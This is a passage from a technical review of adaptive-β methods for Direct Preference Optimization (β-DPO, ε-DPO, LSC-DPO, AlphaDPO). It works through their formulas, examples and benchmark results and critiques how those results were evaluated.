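Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that β-DPO depends on the size of the micro-batch, the group of pairs that a processor handles at once. Developers often split a batch into micro-batches to save memory. In the example above, the standard deviation of β would rise from 0.0075 with 64 pairs to 0.03 with four. With a micro-batch of one, the method becomes the per-pair version that performed badly. The objection is sound for any implementation that computes the average within each micro-batch. Ordinary DPO doesn't have this problem, because its gradients add up across micro-batches.

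### What beta-DPO gained

The main test used Anthropic's comparisons and three sizes of Pythia, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses:

| Model | DPO | Adaptive β, no filter | Adaptive β and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 26.2 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.8 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering with β fixed at 0.1 gave 29.0 for the smallest model (410M) and 53.4 for the largest (2.8B). Filtering therefore accounted for most of the gain at 410M, while adapting β accounted for most of it at 2.8B. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models need more help from the data, and the 410M model did perform better with stricter filtering. But adapting β without filtering added only about 1 point for the two smaller models, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with a few thousand test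 prompts.

Another ablation makes it less clear how much adapting β matters. Wu and colleagues replaced the moving baseline with constants from 0 to 10. With $M_0$ fixed at 10, the 2.8B model's win rate was 56.8, almost the same as the 57.1 it reached with the moving baseline. But if the average gap is 1 and $a$ is 0.6, the formula gives β = −0.44 for a baseline of 10. Either the implementation sets a minimum for β, or it measures the gaps on a different scale from the formula. If it sets a minimum, β must have stayed there for most of the run, which would mean that a tiny constant β did about as well as an adaptive one.

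On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 and that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 21.0 to 23.6. Without length control, Mistral's win rate fell from 21.6 to 20.4. Adding the same rule to SimPO raised the length-controlled scores by about 2 points on each model. The length-controlled scores rose in every case, but each gain is close to the benchmark's sampling error.

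The rule can also use gaps from a separate reward model. With one such model, SimPO on Llama 3 scored 53.7. Setting β for each batch raised the score to 54.9, while setting it for each pair lowered it to 49.1.

Wu and colleagues also tested filters that rank pairs by gradient. The best of these removed the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, and the researchers suspect that many of those pairs have flipped labels. In DPO, the pairs with the largest gradients tend to have the lowest gaps. So the method lowers β on low-gap batches because their pairs are informative, even though some of the lowest-gap pairs are best discarded.

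### Testing a slightly larger and a slightly smaller beta

Lee and colleagues adjust β for each pair by estimating what a small change in it would do. For a small number ε, usually 0.01, they consider two neighbouring values:

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Training a model at each value would be far too expensive. Instead, ε-DPO uses the mixing identity for ideal policies. Write $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the logits of the current policy and the reference. The estimated logits at the two values are

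$$\text{at } \beta^-:\; (1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{at } \beta^+:\; (1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}.$$

The estimate at $\beta^-$ goes slightly past the current policy, away from the reference, and the estimate at $\beta^+$ goes slightly back towards it. Training then compares the log-odds that these two policies and the current one give to the preferred response:

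- If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair uses $\beta^-$ for this step.
- If they rise steadily as β grows, the pair uses $\beta^+$.
- Otherwise the pair keeps β.

After the step, the average of the values used in the batch becomes the new β.

The test needs no extra forward passes, because DPO already runs both models on both responses. But it makes the reference model's outputs harder to compute in advance, because ε-DPO needs the logits for the whole vocabulary at every token, while ordinary DPO needs only one stored number per response. Storing the logits for a 500-token response from Llama 3 takes about 128 megabytes at two bytes per number.

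### One pair, and what the test measures

In the earlier worked pair, the two responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −45 under the policy and −42 and −44 under the reference. The policy's log-odds are therefore 5, the reference's are 2 and the margin is 3. If the probabilities of whole responses could be mixed, the log-odds would be 1.01 × 5 − 0.01 × 2 = 5.03 at $\beta^-$ and 4.97 at $\beta^+$. The log-odds rise as β falls, so ε-DPO lowers β from 0.1 to 0.0990.

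With exact mixing, the log-odds always change by ε times the margin. The test would therefore only check whether the margin is positive, which doesn't require mixing logits.

Mixing token by token adds another term, because the next-token probabilities have to be rescaled at every position. Let $K_w$ be the sum of the reverse KL divergences between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at each position of the preferred response, and $K_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. For small ε, the log-odds at $\beta^-$ are approximately

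$$\Delta_\theta + \varepsilon\big[m - (K_w - K_l)\big],$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-odds. The test lowers β when the margin exceeds $K_w - K_l$ and raises it when the margin is smaller.

Suppose the sums for the worked pair are 6 and 2 nats. Their difference of 4 is larger than the margin of 3, so the log-odds are about 4.99 at $\beta^-$ and 5.01 at $\beta^+$, and β for the same pair is now 0.1010. The sums grow with length, so a long preferred response makes an increase more likely. One example from Lee and colleagues fits this pattern. A user asks for help with sore gums, and the preferred answer is about three times as long as the rejected one. The test results in a larger β even though the reported margin is 30.4.

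ε-DPO generally adjusts β in the opposite direction from β-DPO. Lee and colleagues found that pairs for which the test raises β have smaller implicit-reward margins on average than pairs for which it lowers β. They call the small-margin pairs confusing and argue that a larger β strengthens their training signal. They also dispute that a large margin means a pair is good. In one example, the pair had a margin of 88.0, but the preferred answer to a question about the singer Bessie Smith offered little beyond links, while the rejected answer attempted a biography. β-DPO would raise β for this pair and ε-DPO would lower it.

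A few chosen examples don't show which policy is right more often. A pair with a negative margin may be confusing because it is subtle or because its label is wrong, and ε-DPO raises β in either case.

### A small change per pair and a large drift

At ε = 0.01, the β values for two pairs in the same batch differ by at most 2%. For a pair with a margin of 30 at β = 0.01, choosing $\beta^+$ over $\beta^-$ changes the coefficient in the gradient by only 1.7%. Such small differences seem unlikely to matter much by themselves.

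Each step starts from the average β of the previous batch, so small changes can compound. Suppose that in a batch of 128 pairs, 80 get $\beta^-$, 40 get $\beta^+$ and 8 keep β. The next step's β is then 0.3% lower. One pass through 60,000 pairs takes about 470 steps, and the same split at every step would reduce β to about a quarter of its starting value. If every pair got $\beta^-$ at every step, β would fall by a factor of more than 100.

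Since training makes most margins positive, β seems likely to drift downward. ε-DPO may therefore act mainly as a schedule that lowers β for all pairs together, at a speed set by ε. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that a larger ε made both the KL divergence and the AlpacaEval score grow faster during training, though they credit the gains to adjusting β for each pair separately. One could test the two explanations by giving every pair in a batch the average β and seeing whether the scores change.

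The estimates are also least reliable early in training. The mixing identity assumes that the current policy is optimal for the current β, but at the first step the policy is identical to the reference. All three sets of logits are therefore equal, and the test finds no difference between them. Lee and colleagues suggest that this early unreliability is why runs with a larger ε scored lower at first.

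### Benchmark scores and the trade-off with KL

The table compares methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user prompts, also judged by a GPT-4 model:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
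| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

On Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-controlled score of 35.6, compared with 32.1 for SimPO and 26.8 for DPO. SimPO scored higher than ε-DPO without length control (34.8 against 29.6) and on Arena-Hard (21.0 against 17.2).

Lee and colleagues produced only the ε-DPO figures themselves and copied the rest from earlier papers, whose results don't always agree. For DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, they use a length-controlled score of 26.8, but Wu and colleagues report 21.0 in what is meant to be the same setting. That difference is more than twice the gain Wu and colleagues attribute to β-DPO.

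The Arena-Hard column is hard to check because OpenAI has retired the model that served as the judge. *LSC-DPO* reports scores from a newer judge, GPT-4.1, for a related set of published models. An SFT model based on Llama 3 8B scored 26.4, and its DPO and SimPO versions scored 16.3 and 20.1. Every preference-trained model in the set scored below the SFT model, although the same methods improve AlpacaEval 2 scores. A lead on Arena-Hard may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the training method.

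Lee and colleagues' comparison at equal KL is more informative, because they ran all the methods themselves. They trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's comparisons with DPO, ε-DPO and both versions of TR-DPO, starting from β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They used PairRM, a small reward model, to judge the responses. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO moved further from the reference than either, and it did worse than ε-DPO at the same KL.

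By contrast, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO gave better responses than DPO at a similar KL on Pythia 2.8B. The two studies used different models, judges and prompts, and Lee and colleagues used only one update setting for each version of TR-DPO. They also left β-DPO out of their comparison, so it doesn't show how β-DPO trades off KL against quality.

### The comparison by another group

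The researchers behind *LSC-DPO* ran both methods again on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with training on UltraFeedback. At a starting β of 0.01, Qwen3 scored 17.2 with DPO, 16.4 with β-DPO and 19.4 with ε-DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the same measure for Llama 3 at different starting values:

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
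| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

ε-DPO helps most at 0.05 and 0.1, where β starts too high and has time to come down. It adds almost nothing at 0.01, where β is already good, or at 0.8, where it is probably too far off. This is what one would expect if the drift in β does most of the work. β-DPO stays near its starting value and helps little anywhere. For these two methods, choosing a good starting β matters far more than adapting it afterwards.

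The group had a method of its own to promote, so this isn't a neutral replication. LSC-DPO (learning-signal-controlled DPO) tries to keep the pairs' weights from fading. Once the weight at the average margin has fallen far enough, it updates β after each batch:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\exp\big[-0.1\,(\beta\bar m - 0.4)\big],$$

where $\bar m$ is the batch's average margin. The update stops changing β when $\beta\bar m = 0.4$, so an average margin of 40 nats gives β = 0.01 and one of 80 gives 0.005. The weight at the average margin then stays at σ(−0.4), or about 0.40, however large the margins become.

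Schedules fixed before training, with the same first and last β as LSC-DPO, scored between 19.1 and 20.3, against 22.7 for LSC-DPO. The timing of the fall in β may therefore matter as well as its size, although the 2.4-point gap between LSC-DPO and the highest-scoring fixed schedule is only a little more than one standard error.

LSC-DPO lowers β in step with the margins, so the gradient weights no longer shrink and slow the margins' growth. Limiting how far the policy moves then depends more on the length of training and the learning rate, a drawback that doesn't show up in the benchmark scores. In the one-pair analysis in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, halving β also roughly doubles the training time needed to reach the largest margin that the loss allows. If β is cut late, training may end before the margin reaches its new maximum.

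### Whether one objective remains

The DPO derivation starts from a single price on KL. A price that varies by prompt causes no difficulty. One can write the objective as the average over prompts of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and $Z(x)$ still cancels, because both responses in a pair share the same $\beta(x)$. If a dataset has one pair per prompt, a β for each pair is formally a β for each prompt.

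Pairs on the same prompt can have conflicting target margins if their β values differ. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.1 for A against B and for B against C, each of those margins should be 10 nats, which puts A 20 nats ahead of C. But if β = 0.2 for A against C, the target margin for that pair is only 10 nats. No policy can satisfy all three targets, so the result doesn't correspond to any single KL penalty.

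Even with one pair per prompt, β-DPO and ε-DPO have no fixed objective of this kind. Their β depends on the current policy, so the ideal policy changes during training. The final ideal policy depends on the number of steps and the order of the data. *SP^2DPO* (2026) avoids this by fixing each pair's β before training, based on a language model's annotations of the pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one constant β to convert log-ratios into rewards and puts the strength of each preference in a separate margin term.

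Losing the link to one objective would matter more if that link had kept ordinary DPO close to the reference. The failures described earlier remain at any positive β:

- **Joint falls in probability.** A fall by the same factor in both responses still leaves the margin unchanged. ε-DPO's sums $K_w$ and $K_l$ do pick up changes to other tokens, but only their difference enters the test, and the test only nudges β.
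- **Unanimous labels.** The optimal margin is still infinite, and lowering β makes training approach it with less resistance.
- **Circular preferences.** The margins around a cycle still can't all be positive, because multiplying each by its own positive β doesn't change its sign.

Using a separate β for each pair could fix a milder misfit. In the earlier example, where 70% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, margins of 10, 10 and 20 nats with β values of 0.085, 0.085 and 0.042 fit all three percentages. But neither β-DPO nor ε-DPO sets β for this purpose.

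### Adapting the target margin

Other methods leave β alone and change how large a margin each pair must reach. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* uses ratings of the two responses. If $\Delta_r$ is the difference in ratings, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_r\Big),$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how many nats a rating point is worth. With a rating difference of 2 and $\beta_1 = 0.2$, the pair's weight is one half when the margin is 10 nats, whereas in DPO it is one half at zero. An obviously better response therefore has to move further ahead than a slightly better one.

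A target that always favours the labelled winner changes the preferences the model learns. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer $y_1$ and the loss subtracts 1 from the scaled margin of whichever response won. The optimal scaled margin is then about 2.15 instead of 1.39, which implies a 90% preference. The strength of the KL penalty stays the same, but the implicit reward gap is too large. The larger gap may be worthwhile if the ratings contain information that the labels lack.

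*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy itself to adjust each pair's target margin. Its loss uses SimPO's average log-probabilities and adds $\alpha M^*$ to SimPO's constant target γ. $M^*$ is the pair's scaled margin against the reference, measured in standard deviations from the average over the training data, and is held constant when computing the gradient. Pairs with above-average margins get a higher target and so keep more weight, while pairs with below-average margins, perhaps because of a wrong label, get a lower target. AlphaDPO's best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 58.7.

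The theory behind AlphaDPO is weaker. The method reduces to SimPO at α = 0, and the paper claims that it corresponds to DPO at α = 1. But at α = 1, before normalisation, the policy's log-odds cancel and leave only β times the reference's log-odds, whereas DPO subtracts the reference's log-odds from the policy's. The argument that AlphaDPO controls KL also replaces an average over all possible next tokens with the log-ratios of the tokens in the dataset, so it guarantees nothing about text outside the dataset.

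*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes its margins from a separate reward model, so the adjustment doesn't depend on the policy's mistakes. *MixDPO* (2026) treats the strength of preference as a random variable that varies across the population, which lets it describe disagreement between people in a way that a single adaptive β can't. For example, if half the population has β = 0.02 and half has β = 0.5, the predicted preference at a margin of 10 nats is 77%, the average of 55% and 99%.

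Gains of 2 or 3 points from any of these methods need several training runs to confirm. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with many DPO variants, using five random seeds for each, and tested it on grade-school mathematics. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. ODPO, which adds an offset to the margin, averaged 48.4%. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, but even that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.
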